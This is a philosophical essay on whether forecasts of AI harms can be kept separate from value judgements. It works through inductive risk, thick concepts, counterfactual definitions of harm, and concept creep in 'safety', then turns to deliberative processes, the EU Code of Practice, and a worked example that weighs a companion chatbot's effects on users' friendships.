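Much of the dispute becomes easier once we separate the ways values can affect a forecast. One is by influencing which question people study. People who care about friendship will pay for trials that measure it, while others may prefer to study sleep. The funeral case also concerns the choice of question, provided that the researchers fix their resolution criterion before they see the data. "Met no friends" and "met friends at most once" are different outcomes, and a forecaster can give a correct probability for each. Choosing a question based on values doesn't prevent us from separating prediction from value judgements, although people may get good answers to a question they didn't ask.

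Values can also affect how precise a forecast is. Douglas cites an estimate that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats costs about $3 million, so researchers can't add animals indefinitely. The cautious group, whose decision is still open, has more reason than the permissive one to pay for a trial of 800 people. A smaller trial makes the forecast less certain but doesn't by itself push it up or down. Defenders of separation can accept this, as long as the forecaster says how uncertain she is.

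They can't accept that values should affect the answer itself, so that someone who believes the risk is 1.9% reports 3% to be on the safe side. Douglas's advice about borderline slides has this effect if a pathologist follows it without saying so. Jeffrey's reply is a good reason not to adjust the answer this way, and a forecaster who expects to be graded by a proper scoring rule also has a selfish reason.

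The objection keeps some of its force because choices about precision can turn into choices about the answer. Imagine a forecaster who rechecks her data whenever the result is above 1% and stops as soon as it is below. She can defend each check as ordinary care, but her forecasts will tend to be too low. A similar bias arises if she looks hard for models on which the chatbot is harmless and never thinks of the square root.

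*Objectivity #3*, a post on a statistics blog, suggests that a responsible report on a risk should explain how the researchers' methods raised or lowered their chances of finding it. If the forecaster says she stopped checking once the figure fell below 1%, the cautious group can discount it. This is only a partial remedy, because she can't disclose that she left out a model that never occurred to her.

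## The objection that "harm" is already a value judgement

Suppose a forecaster knew exactly what the companion chatbot would do to every user. She would face no inductive risk, because she couldn't be wrong about the facts, but she would still have to decide whether to call the results harm. Some philosophers think forecasts can't be separated from values here. They argue that a word like "harm" describes and evaluates at once, and that nobody can remove the evaluation and keep a neutral description.

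### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call concepts such as courage, cruelty and rudeness *thick*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. If Max calls Jane courageous, he both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk.

The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word could be separated. He compared thick words to ethnic slurs, which pick out a nationality and add contempt. People who don't feel the contempt can use the neutral name for the nationality instead. If "harm" works like this, forecasters can use a neutral equivalent and leave the evaluation to readers.

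Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that "cruel" has no neutral equivalent. "Causing deep suffering" doesn't mean the same thing, because surgeons caused deep suffering before there were anaesthetics and weren't usually cruel. Somebody who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her using her talent may also be very cruel without causing any obvious pain.

John McDowell gave a more general argument, using the word "chaste". If a neutral description settled what the word applies to, an outsider who didn't understand the sexual morality behind it could learn the description and predict how insiders would use the word in new cases. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, and concluded that there is no such description.

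His argument is less damaging to forecasters than it first appears. Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "thick concept" and accepted the argument, thought an anthropologist had to grasp the insiders' outlook imaginatively but didn't have to share it. Similarly, a forecaster may need to understand why Ben cares about friendship to predict which chatbots he will object to, but she can still agree with Ana.

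Dupré (2007), in *Fact and Value*, argues that people care about a neutral measure of violence only because it stands in for the ordinary word "violent", which expresses criticism. Suppose psychologists define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. "Sam is violent" then looks like a plain fact, but nobody has a reason to act on a score from such a measure until they know whether it is high, or bad.

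Dupré's strongest example is rape. People once thought it impossible for a man to rape his wife, because they thought she had no right to refuse him. Anyone who held that moral view would have left every rape within marriage out of a count of rapes, however careful the count.

Dupré concludes that there is no sharp line between fact and value in the matters people care about. He is right that values explain why people count some things and ignore others, but that doesn't make the resulting count a value judgement. Two people who disagree about whether five acts of aggression an hour is too many can still agree that Sam committed six.

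### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls an empirical claim *mixed* if it concerns a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Testing this claim takes data, but someone must first decide what well-being is. Different psychologists define it as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well.

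Alexandrova cites a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure life evaluation or emotional well-being.

One remedy, which Alexandrova takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the claim conditional. A researcher could say, "If well-being is life satisfaction, the chatbot lowers it," without endorsing the definition. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which definitions to test. Researchers can't test them all, because there are others besides the three from psychology, such as well-being as knowledge of God. She also thinks that leaving the choice to philosophers or voters wouldn't work well, because similar choices recur throughout a study and because it would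 waste what scientists have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to think attachment was crucial to a child's well-being because they knew how institutions affected orphans.

Peters (2020) defends the conditional version in *Values in science*. He points out that whoever chooses the definitions should listen to any scientists who know something useful about values, so a division of labour needn't waste their knowledge. Scientists can also choose a definition for non-moral reasons, for example because nobody has studied it yet.

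Peters seems right that a conditional claim can be true or false regardless of what its reader values. But Alexandrova's worry about the choice of definitions remains. Even many sound studies of life satisfaction would be of little use to someone who thinks well-being is something else.

Her own proposal is to keep mixed claims and guard against two dangers. One is *imposition*, where scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is *inattention*, where scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She proposes three rules:

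- state the value judgements behind the methods and measures;
- check whether the result holds under each of the competing definitions;
- if it doesn't, let the affected people, researchers and policy-makers deliberate about which definition to use.

She gives the UK Office for National Statistics as an example of consultation. Between 2010 and 2012, it asked the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete. Its final measure combined subjective items, such as happiness, with objective ones, such as life expectancy.

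The second rule could save forecasters a lot of argument. If the companion chatbot worsened its users' moods, made them less satisfied with their lives and left them with fewer friends, Ana and Ben could agree that it was bad for the users without settling what well-being is. The average result of Fang and colleagues fails this test, because users became less lonely but also socialised less.

### Manipulation and dependence

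AI evaluators use thick concepts besides harm, such as manipulation. Suppose a chatbot replies to a user's goodnight with "Stay a bit longer, I'll miss you." Ben calls this manipulation. Ana thinks it is the kind of thing a friend might say. They could agree that the message keeps users talking for eleven more minutes on average and still disagree about whether it is a fair way to influence a lonely person. As with Dupré's example of marriage, how many cases someone counts depends partly on what they think people are entitled to.

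The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that are likely to cause harm, so officials applying it must interpret two thick concepts, manipulation and harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025) observe in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the Act doesn't explicitly define psychological harm, and that some scholars want a broad reading that covers general mental health.

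"Dependence" seems more descriptive. An evaluator could count the users who try to cut down and fail, or who become distressed when the service is unavailable. But people also depend on their spouses and hearing aids, and we don't usually think this is a problem. Counting failed attempts to cut down relies on what users themselves want, so both Ana and Ben might find it informative. But it would miss the user Ben worries about most, who is content to talk to the chatbot every night and never tries to stop.

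### Harmed compared with what?

A precise mathematical definition of harm might seem to avoid these disputes. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), start from the common idea that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare what happens to a person with what would have happened under a *default action*. The expected harm of an action *a*, compared with a default $\bar a$, is

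$$E[h \mid a] = \sum_{y,\,y^*} P(Y_a = y,\; Y_{\bar a} = y^*) \times \max\left(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\right)$$

Here $Y_a$ and $Y_{\bar a}$ are the outcomes the same person would have under the action and under the default, and $U$ is how good an outcome is for that person. Because of the maximum, only people who would have done better under the default count towards the total, so benefits to other people can't cancel their losses.

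Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive with either treatment. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody. The second kills one patient in five, and half of those patients would have recovered without it, so the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

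A trial that recorded only who survived couldn't distinguish between two treatments with the same survival rate, even if one harmed nobody and the other killed some patients who would have lived without it. If 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the share of patients harmed in this sense could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so checking a forecast of this kind of harm requires a causal model of how the treatment works as well as a count of deaths.

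The definition also does not specify which default action to use. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. There may be no equally natural choice for a chatbot. Suppose the company could also release a gentler version, which stops after half an hour and suggests calling a friend. The table gives invented forecasts of how many hours a week users would spend with other people six months later.

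| Users | Share of users | No chatbot | Gentler version | Chatbot as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 75% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shy | 20% | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Newly bereaved | 5% | 8 | 8 | 5 |

We assume for now that fewer hours are always worse. Compared with no chatbot, the planned version harms only the newly bereaved, so the probability that it harms a given user is 5%. Compared with the gentler version, it also harms the shy users, so the probability is 25%. A group that accepted at most a 10% chance of harming a user would release the chatbot if it used no chatbot as the baseline, but withhold it if it used the gentler version.

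Both calculations use the same forecasts of events. The company will probably prefer the first baseline, while a critic who thinks it owed its users the gentler version will prefer the second. More data on hours of contact wouldn't settle what the company owes its users.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a *default utility*, a level of well-being, instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have left her better off. They object that a definition based on default actions gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did not depart from it and so, on that definition, did no harm.

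A default utility also has to be based on something. Beckers and colleagues discuss a diner who decides not to tip his waiter. They think it plausible that he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, and they think he doesn't in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The events are the same in both places, and only the default differs.

The chatbot's probability of harm also depends on the default. If the default is eight hours of company a week, the planned version leaves both shy and newly bereaved users below it, and the probability of harm is 25%. If the default is six hours, only the newly bereaved fall below it, and the probability is 5%. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly what people disagree about. Richens and colleagues comment in an appendix to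 *Counterfactual harm* that the default utility plays a similar role to their own default action.

A judgement of harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a crash that would have injured him more severely. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him because he could have swerved safely. If he could have, and we include an alert among the alternatives, the car strictly harmed him. Bob's driving skill is an empirical matter, but whether the manufacturer should have enabled the car to alert him is partly a moral one.

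### When "safety" widens

These definitions at least keep the meaning of "harm" fixed once somebody has chosen a baseline, whereas meanings drift in ordinary use. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has undergone *concept creep*, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way concepts related to harm gradually widen. They can widen vertically, to cover milder cases, or horizontally, to cover different kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one, but later came to include single acts and aggression by adults at work.

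Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Even this definition includes a value judgement about which risks are acceptable. They find that in discussions of AI, people now also use "safety" to cover systemic injustice and human extinction (horizontal creep), and low mood and emotional well-being (vertical creep).

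They compare recent statements by governments, research institutes and academics with the engineering definition, but they don't measure how any one group's usage changed. Some of what they call creep may therefore be a difference between two fields, as they partly acknowledge. Still, their examples leave little doubt that people now use the word to mean very different things.

Fearnley and Habli think the widening could encourage developers to state which harms they have considered, but they don't say whether it is good or bad overall. The widening has also led to disputes about the field's purpose. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

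Widening makes results hard to compare over time, a problem Fearnley and Habli don't discuss. Suppose evaluators follow 1,000 users of a chatbot in each of two years and find the following cases (the numbers are invented).

| Year | Severe psychological injury | Low mood only | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Third | 2 | 40 | 2 | 42 |

Under either definition, the chatbot has become safer. But if the evaluators used the narrow definition in the first year and the wide one in the third, they would report an increase from 4 cases to 42. They can correct this by applying both definitions to both years, if somebody recorded the cases of low mood in the first year, when they didn't count as a safety problem. Similarly, a forecast that "safety incidents will rise" could come true because people changed what they call an incident.

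### Forecasting the outcomes instead

The natural reply to this objection is to forecast specific outcomes instead of harm, just as one could forecast the ratio between two groups' selection rates instead of "discrimination". When people say that a system will harm, manipulate or endanger its users, the forecaster asks what they expect to happen, then gives a probability for each outcome and states the baseline. Readers can then decide whether to call the outcome harm.

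This works well for the baselines. The company and its critic can both accept that "5% of the chatbot's users will see people less than they would have with no chatbot, and 25% will see people less than they would have with the gentler version." It also works for concept creep, because forecasters can predict "low mood" and "severe psychological injury" separately, whether or not anyone calls them safety problems.

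The reply holds even if Hare is wrong about thick concepts, because a forecaster only has to describe what the chatbot will do, and what will follow, in enough detail for Ben to judge whether it is manipulation. She doesn't need a neutral phrase that covers every case of manipulation and nothing else.

In the companion chatbot example, Ana and Ben can agree on hours of human contact if the resolution criterion specifies whether video calls and standing next to someone in a queue count.

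"Genuine companionship" is much harder. Suppose Ben says he fears that users will lose it. If we ask what he means, he might mention having someone to call in an emergency, or someone who would notice if the user stopped turning up. A forecaster can estimate how many users will have such a person. But Ben might point out that a neighbour could do all this out of pity, and that pity isn't companionship. He may reject every list of features and still recognise companionship when he sees it, much as McDowell would predict.

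A forecaster could still predict Ben's verdict without adopting his values. Suppose a panel of people who share his outlook interviews a user. The forecaster could estimate the probability that most of the panel will say the user has genuine companions. Ana can agree about what the panel said even if she thinks its standard is absurd. Peters similarly suggests that scientists could report how many people accept a given definition of well-being. A forecast of the panel's verdict is less useful to Ana, and it may fail if the panel's standards change.

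Outcome descriptions may also need to include causes. Many doctors would prefer whichever of the two treatments for the fatal disease never kills a patient who would have lived without it, even though the survival rates are the same. To respect that preference, the forecaster has to estimate how many patients will die *because of* the treatment.

### What goes on the list

Even if every outcome is described neutrally, somebody has to choose which outcomes to include. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, call the danger of choosing badly *representational risk*. They distinguish it from inductive risk because a decision about what to represent, or how, is adequate or inadequate for a purpose rather than true or false, and people choose purposes according to their values.

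One of their examples is a clinical trial that compares adalimumab with methotrexate. The trial may be accurate in every detail, but it doesn't show how either drug compares with sulfasalazine.

Someone must choose which outcomes to list for the chatbot. A company could publish accurate forecasts of how the chatbot affects loneliness but omit how it affects contact with friends. SafetyAnalyst has the same limitation, since communities can change the weights given to the harms on its list but not the list itself.

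Somebody also has to decide whose outcomes count. If a user spends three fewer hours a week with his sister, she loses that time too, but a forecast about users leaves her out. The forecast period also matters, because a bereaved user might see fewer people for six months but more people after two years. A six-month forecast and a two-year forecast could both be right, and a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

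The level of detail can hide a disagreement altogether. In the table of weekly hours, the average user would spend 9.10 hours with other people without a chatbot and 9.15 with the planned version. So a forecaster could truthfully report that the chatbot slightly increases human contact, without mentioning that newly bereaved users lose three hours a week.

Harvard and Winsberg conclude that nobody can make these decisions without values, and that reporting probabilities preserves the value-free ideal only in unlikely circumstances. They quote an example from Winsberg's earlier work. In 1925, when most scientists thought it improbable that smoking caused cancer, a society had to decide whether to pay for a study. Its decision would affect the probability scientists later assigned to the hypothesis, but nobody could predict in which direction.

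Paying for a study out of concern for smokers doesn't push its forecast in a known direction, any more than paying for a larger trial does, and this supports separating prediction from value judgements. The choice of what to study is more dangerous when people can guess the results. A company that expects good news about loneliness and bad news about friendships can mislead the public by studying only loneliness, even if every forecast it publishes is accurate. The remedy is to let people who disagree with the company add outcomes to the list, which is easier than persuading them to share the company's values.

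Adding outcomes isn't enough if people mean different things by the same word. Hanna Wallach and colleagues address this with a framework from the social sciences in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024). They want evaluators to turn the *background concept*, the broad and often conflicting set of meanings a term has, into a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition. Only then should evaluators build an instrument, such as a questionnaire, to measure it.

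The background concept of "dependence" might include heavy use, distress when the service is unavailable and loss of other relationships. An evaluation team might define dependence as "repeated failure to cut down despite wanting to" and write questions to detect it. If Ben objects to the result, the team can ask whether he thinks the questions miss such cases or the definition leaves out what matters. Better questions could resolve the first objection, but the second is about the definition and may be a disagreement about values.

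Wallach and colleagues' order of work makes such disputes easier to find, and it would have exposed the change in definition between the first and third years of the safety count. It doesn't require everyone to accept one definition. The team could measure failed attempts to cut down for Ana and lost friendships for Ben, and publish a separate forecast for each. Each added definition takes more work, so the team would still have to decide whose definitions were worth including.

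## The intermediate view: settle openly the values a forecast needs

Both objections leave somebody with choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which outcomes to list, which models to try and when to stop checking. People who take an intermediate view accept that values will often guide these choices. They want the right people to make the choices openly, preferably before anyone has seen the results, and they want forecasters to show what different choices would have changed.

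*The importance of values for science* (Douglas, 2023) argues that scientists should be as open about their values as about their evidence, because the values behind their decisions are part of what makes them worth trusting. One example is a scientist deciding when to announce early signs that a new virus could cause a pandemic. Announcing too soon could lead to needless restrictions, while waiting too long could let the virus spread unchecked.

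Disclosing the values behind a forecast doesn't by itself help readers much in using it. Readers who know that a forecaster especially wanted to avoid missing a harm can guess that her figure is too high, but not by how much. They also need to see what she would have forecast under other assumptions.

### Talking before the analysis and during it

The National Academies' 1996 report *Understanding Risk* is an influential official version of the intermediate view, and it loosened the earlier division between assessing risks and managing them. It argues that describing a risk to decision-makers involves complex value judgements, so technical experts need to talk to the citizens who have a stake in the decision. These citizens may lack technical training, but they know things the experts don't, and they often have strong views and considerable power.

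The committee called its method the *analytic-deliberative process*. Analysis means answering factual questions by systematic methods, and deliberation means people discussing the issues. Before the analysis, officials, scientists and affected citizens agree on what the problem is, how they will work, and which options and outcomes to study. Analysts then gather information, and the group helps make it useful to the decision-makers. The analysts return to the group whenever their findings raise a question it hasn't considered.

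For the companion chatbot, the group might decide at the start to study friendships as well as loneliness, and to compare the product with the gentler version. If the analysts then found that everyone in the trial had talked to the chatbot for two hours a day, they would return to the group, because they would have to choose how to extrapolate to people who talk less. The group can ask to see the results under each extrapolation, or say it would rather wait for another trial, but it can't decide by vote which extrapolation is true.

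The National Academies committee also thought deliberation helps people understand a risk, and complained that others had neglected this. It pointed out that scientists already deliberate when they review one another's papers. Users of the chatbot could help in a similar way. If they told the analysts they mostly talk to it on the bus, the analysts would have reason to doubt that every minute of chatting replaces a minute with friends.

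Hicks and colleagues cite Douglas's observation, in a 2009 book, that the report doesn't discuss how to judge whether the evidence is sufficient or the uncertainty acceptable. These are the judgements to which the argument from inductive risk applies. Hicks and colleagues think people could extend the process to cover them, and say that Douglas describes a group that did so successfully.

### By what authority?

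MacGillivray asks what moral or political authority scientists have to decide which social consequences are better than others. Nobody elected them, and their training doesn't cover what the public values. Even a science adviser appointed by an elected official doesn't answer directly to voters. If scientists let their own values shape their forecasts, they seem to be imposing those values on everyone else.

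Hicks and colleagues reply that scientists can use the public's values instead of their own. They cite Kristen Intemann, who thinks value judgements in climate modelling are legitimate when they promote aims the public has democratically endorsed. They also cite Andrew Schroeder, who thinks scientists should take their values from elected officials or from an agency's legal duties, such as a duty to protect human health. Hicks and colleagues add that even if it is undemocratic for scientists to impose their values, that doesn't show how anyone could do science without values.

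MacGillivray objects that public participation has mostly been about how to frame a problem, and hasn't extended to drawing conclusions from the data. Hicks and colleagues agree that this needs more work, but compare it to informed consent in medical research. Proper consent is sometimes very difficult to obtain, and the response has been to set up ethics committees and train researchers rather than give up on consent.

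Their reply answers the charge that scientists must impose private values. But the public doesn't have a single set of values for scientists to borrow. If 60% of people agree with Ana, a forecast that reflects the majority's view of which errors are worse is no more useful to Ben than one that reflects the forecaster's. Public values can also lead people to count caution twice, as a forecaster's can. They seem much better suited to choosing the outcomes, deciding how much to spend on precision, and setting the weights.

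Rules that fix the methods in advance would take some choices away from individual scientists. MacGillivray notes that many regulators already have such rules for uncertain cases. Hicks and colleagues answer that the rules help only if whoever writes them has considered the consequences of different errors. They also quote Douglas's warning that rigid guidelines can "run roughshod over the scientific complexities of specific cases".

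### Where the EU's Code puts the value judgements

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups for the Code's chapter on safety and security. The chapter concerns *systemic risks*, those that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could have significant effects across the EU. It covers companies that develop such models, not companies that only build a companion chatbot on top of one.

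A company that signs the Code agrees to follow four steps before it puts a model on the market. All four need value judgements.

| Step | What the company does | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Lists what could go wrong and writes scenarios | Which effects are bad enough to list |
| Analyse each risk | Gathers information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm | How severe one harm is compared with another, and when to stop testing |
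| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Applies criteria it has fixed in advance, with a safety margin | How much risk is too much, and how wide the margin should be |
| If they aren't, reduce them and start again | Adds safeguards, or restricts or withholds the model | Which benefits to give up for safety |

The analysis is therefore less empirical than it looks. A company may express its estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", which combines probability with severity. Or it may give ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros. These ranges are closer to a forecast, but they suit a cyberattack better than the loss of a friend, for which a count of the people affected would be more useful.

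The first step also involves thick concepts. Companies must always consider four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The Code explains this as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs, on a large scale or among important decision-makers. To apply that definition, someone has to decide when persuasion becomes distortion. The Code mentions public mental health only as an example of what a company should draw on when compiling its list of risks.

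The safety margin helps separate forecasts from caution. Companies apply it when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, including any inaccuracy in similar past assessments. The estimate itself can then stay as accurate as possible. Companies must describe the margin in their reports to the EU's AI Office, so officials could at least notice if a company had added caution to the estimate as well.

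Oddly, the third step does not have to use the result of the second. A company estimates the probability of harm, but it must normally define its acceptance criteria by what the model *can do*, and it can choose whether to include risk estimates as well. So it could estimate a 4% chance of a harm and then decide based on a test score.

The company also chooses its own criteria. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, but thinks that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents a company from relaxing them just before a release. Companies must disclose whether and how outsiders influence these decisions, but they don't have to give outsiders any influence. The suggested ways of gathering information include interviews with lay people and community consultations, but being consulted is much less than having a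 say in what counts as acceptable. CSET also criticises how little the public will see, since companies need to publish summaries only under limited conditions.

### How much testing, and how much risk

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine how much testing a regulator may demand, a question close to the one Douglas found missing from the 1996 report. Under EU law a requirement must be *proportionate*, which means it must meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to a legitimate aim, and necessary, meaning that nothing less burdensome would work equally well. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

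Their example is the risk that criminals will use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In one cheap test, the model sees the section of code where someone has planted a flaw. A second test better matches the conditions in which security experts work, and a third covers many more flaws at greater expense. A model that clearly fails the cheap test is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. A regulator could therefore begin with the cheap test and demand a harder one only if the results are worrying or inconclusive.

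Science can rule out any test that costs more than an equally informative alternative. The remaining tests form a Pareto frontier, like the eight best bullets in Denver, and Mougan and colleagues accept that choosing among them takes a normative judgement. Deciding whether a small difference in informativeness matters also takes one. Mougan and colleagues want evaluators to continue until they have adequate confidence in the estimate, but don't say how much is adequate. Evaluators could stop when no plausible result would change any group's decision. The groups' values would then determine how much evidence to collect, but wouldn't alter the forecast.

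How much *risk* to accept is a separate question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with older industries. (Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.) In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, and Ziosi and colleagues object that these neglect factors outside the model, such as who might want to misuse it. They also note that in aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

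Many AI developers judge a model by its *marginal* risk, or how much riskier it is than a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose the first version of a model has a 0.6% chance of causing a disaster, and the developer accepts any new version that is at most a tenth riskier than the last. After six new versions, the risk could reach 0.6% × 1.1⁶, or about 1.06%. The cautious group, with its threshold of 1%, would reject that model, although every new version passed the developer's test.

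Ziosi and colleagues don't propose solutions. They mention suggestions that the public help set the thresholds, for example through panels representing different interests, but say that methods for involving affected people remain limited or little used. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model, or whether an improvement elsewhere could make up for it. Ana and Ben could easily disagree about that if a new version of the chatbot prevented some suicides but caused more users to lose their friends.

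### A protocol for the companion chatbot

Suppose a consumer agency brings together Ana's group, Ben's group, some users and their relatives. Anyone may add an outcome to the list if both groups can agree on how to tell whether it happened, and nobody may remove one. Ana's group adds relief from loneliness, which the participants agree to measure with a questionnaire. Ben's group adds losing at least two hours of company a week, and no longer meeting friends at all. Before anyone sees the trial's results, the participants agree to count someone who met a friend only once in six months as having stopped meeting friends.

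By this rule, 12 of the 80 people in the trial stopped. Suppose that another 30 lost at least two hours of company a week and that 16 became less lonely, with no such changes in the comparison group. As before, the analysts must extrapolate from two hours of talking a day to 32 minutes. They don't know whether the loss of company is proportional to the time spent talking or to the square of that time. They also don't know whether short chats relieve loneliness as much as long ones, or whether the relief is proportional to the time. They take these questions back to the participants, who ask for forecasts under all four combinations.

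Each group then sets its weights. Both give +1 for each user who becomes less lonely. Ana's group gives 0 for each user who sees less of other people, because it doesn't mind that, and −2 for each user who stops meeting friends, because that person may have nobody to call in an emergency. Ben's group gives −1 and −5 for the same two outcomes. The table shows the forecasts for every 1,000 users and each group's total.

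| Relief from short chats | Loss of company | Less lonely | See people less | Stop meeting friends | Ana's group | Ben's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as long chats | Square of time | 200 | 27 | 11 | +178 | +118 |
| Same as long chats | Proportional | 200 | 100 | 40 | +120 | −100 |
| Proportional | Square of time | 53 | 27 | 11 | +31 | −29 |
| Proportional | Proportional | 53 | 100 | 40 | −27 | −247 |

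In the second row, for example, Ben's total is 200 − 100 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −100. Both groups would release the chatbot if the first row is right and withhold it if the last row is right. In the two middle rows, they disagree only because their weights differ.

The groups still need to know how likely each row is. Suppose the forecasters think the two assumptions about company are equally likely and give a 60% chance that short chats relieve loneliness as well as long ones, treating the two questions as independent. The average is then about +90 for Ana's group and −50 for Ben's. Ben's group would favour release if it became more than about 73% sure that the loss of company depends on the square of the time. A trial of half-hour chats might make it that sure. Ana's group would favour release whatever it learned about company alone, because its average would be about +61 even if the loss were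 certain to be proportional to the time.

The agency would publish the whole table, with the groups' reasons for their weights and a list of the assumptions the analysts considered but left out. It would still have to decide what to do while the groups disagree. It could ask for the same forecasts for the gentler version, which both groups might prefer, just as both sides in Denver preferred the new bullet.

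### Cost, capture and refusal

All this takes time and money, and nobody has shown convincingly that it is worth it. The National Academies committee admitted that many of its examples of deliberation had never been carefully evaluated, and that the parts of the process had no clear definition of success. It also called worries about practicality legitimate, and advised working out what kind of decision people face and matching the process to it. A company can't convene a panel for every small update to a chatbot, but it can use one list of outcomes for several products, much as the Code lets companies reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

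Whoever runs the process can also bias it by choosing the participants, the forecasters or the options. Suppose the chatbot's maker runs it and adds "feels calmer" and "looks forward to the evening" to the list of outcomes. If the same 200 users who report less loneliness also report both of these, and each counts +1, Ben's total in the second row rises from −100 to +300 without anybody being better off. Ben's group could object only if it had been invited and noticed the overlap. Ziosi and colleagues report a related concern about "pluralism washing", in which technical ways of balancing many people's values in an AI system leave deeper inequalities of power untouched. Having an independent agency run the process would help, and so would letting uninvited groups submit their own outcomes.

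Some groups may reject the list of outcomes itself. In 2001 the tobacco company Philip Morris apologised for a study it had commissioned, which counted the money the Czech government saved when smokers died early as a benefit of smoking. If the chatbot's maker listed "fewer visits from social workers" as a saving, Ben's group could give it a weight of zero, but the group might instead object that listing the item already treats lonely people as a cost, and walk out. The rule that nobody may remove an outcome protects minorities' concerns, but it also means that some participants will find outcomes on the list that they consider indecent.

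Other people will refuse to give weights because they think simulated friendship is wrong whatever its effects. The agency can publish their objection in their own words and leave their column of the table blank. It shouldn't fill the column with zeros, because that would make these people look indifferent.

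## Do people with different values forecast the same harms?

The table of forecasts for the companion chatbot helped Ana's group and Ben's group only because both accepted it, and in practice they might not. If people who dislike such chatbots also expect them to end more friendships, Ben's group will distrust forecasters whom Ana's group finds sensible, and their dispute about values will continue as a dispute about probabilities. There is some evidence on this from experts, forecasters and paid raters, but most of it comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

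### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines how prominent people argue about AI. It uses almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and writers, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the premises behind each one, then sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final choice.

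For each of three topics, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, even if the two had never met. The models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a *root* if it would remain after the speakers settled their other differences. The table shows the average share of roots of each type.

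| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

On existential risk and jobs, most of the roots are causal claims and forecasts. Value judgements make up about a sixth of the premises that the paired speakers use on each topic, but a smaller share of the roots.

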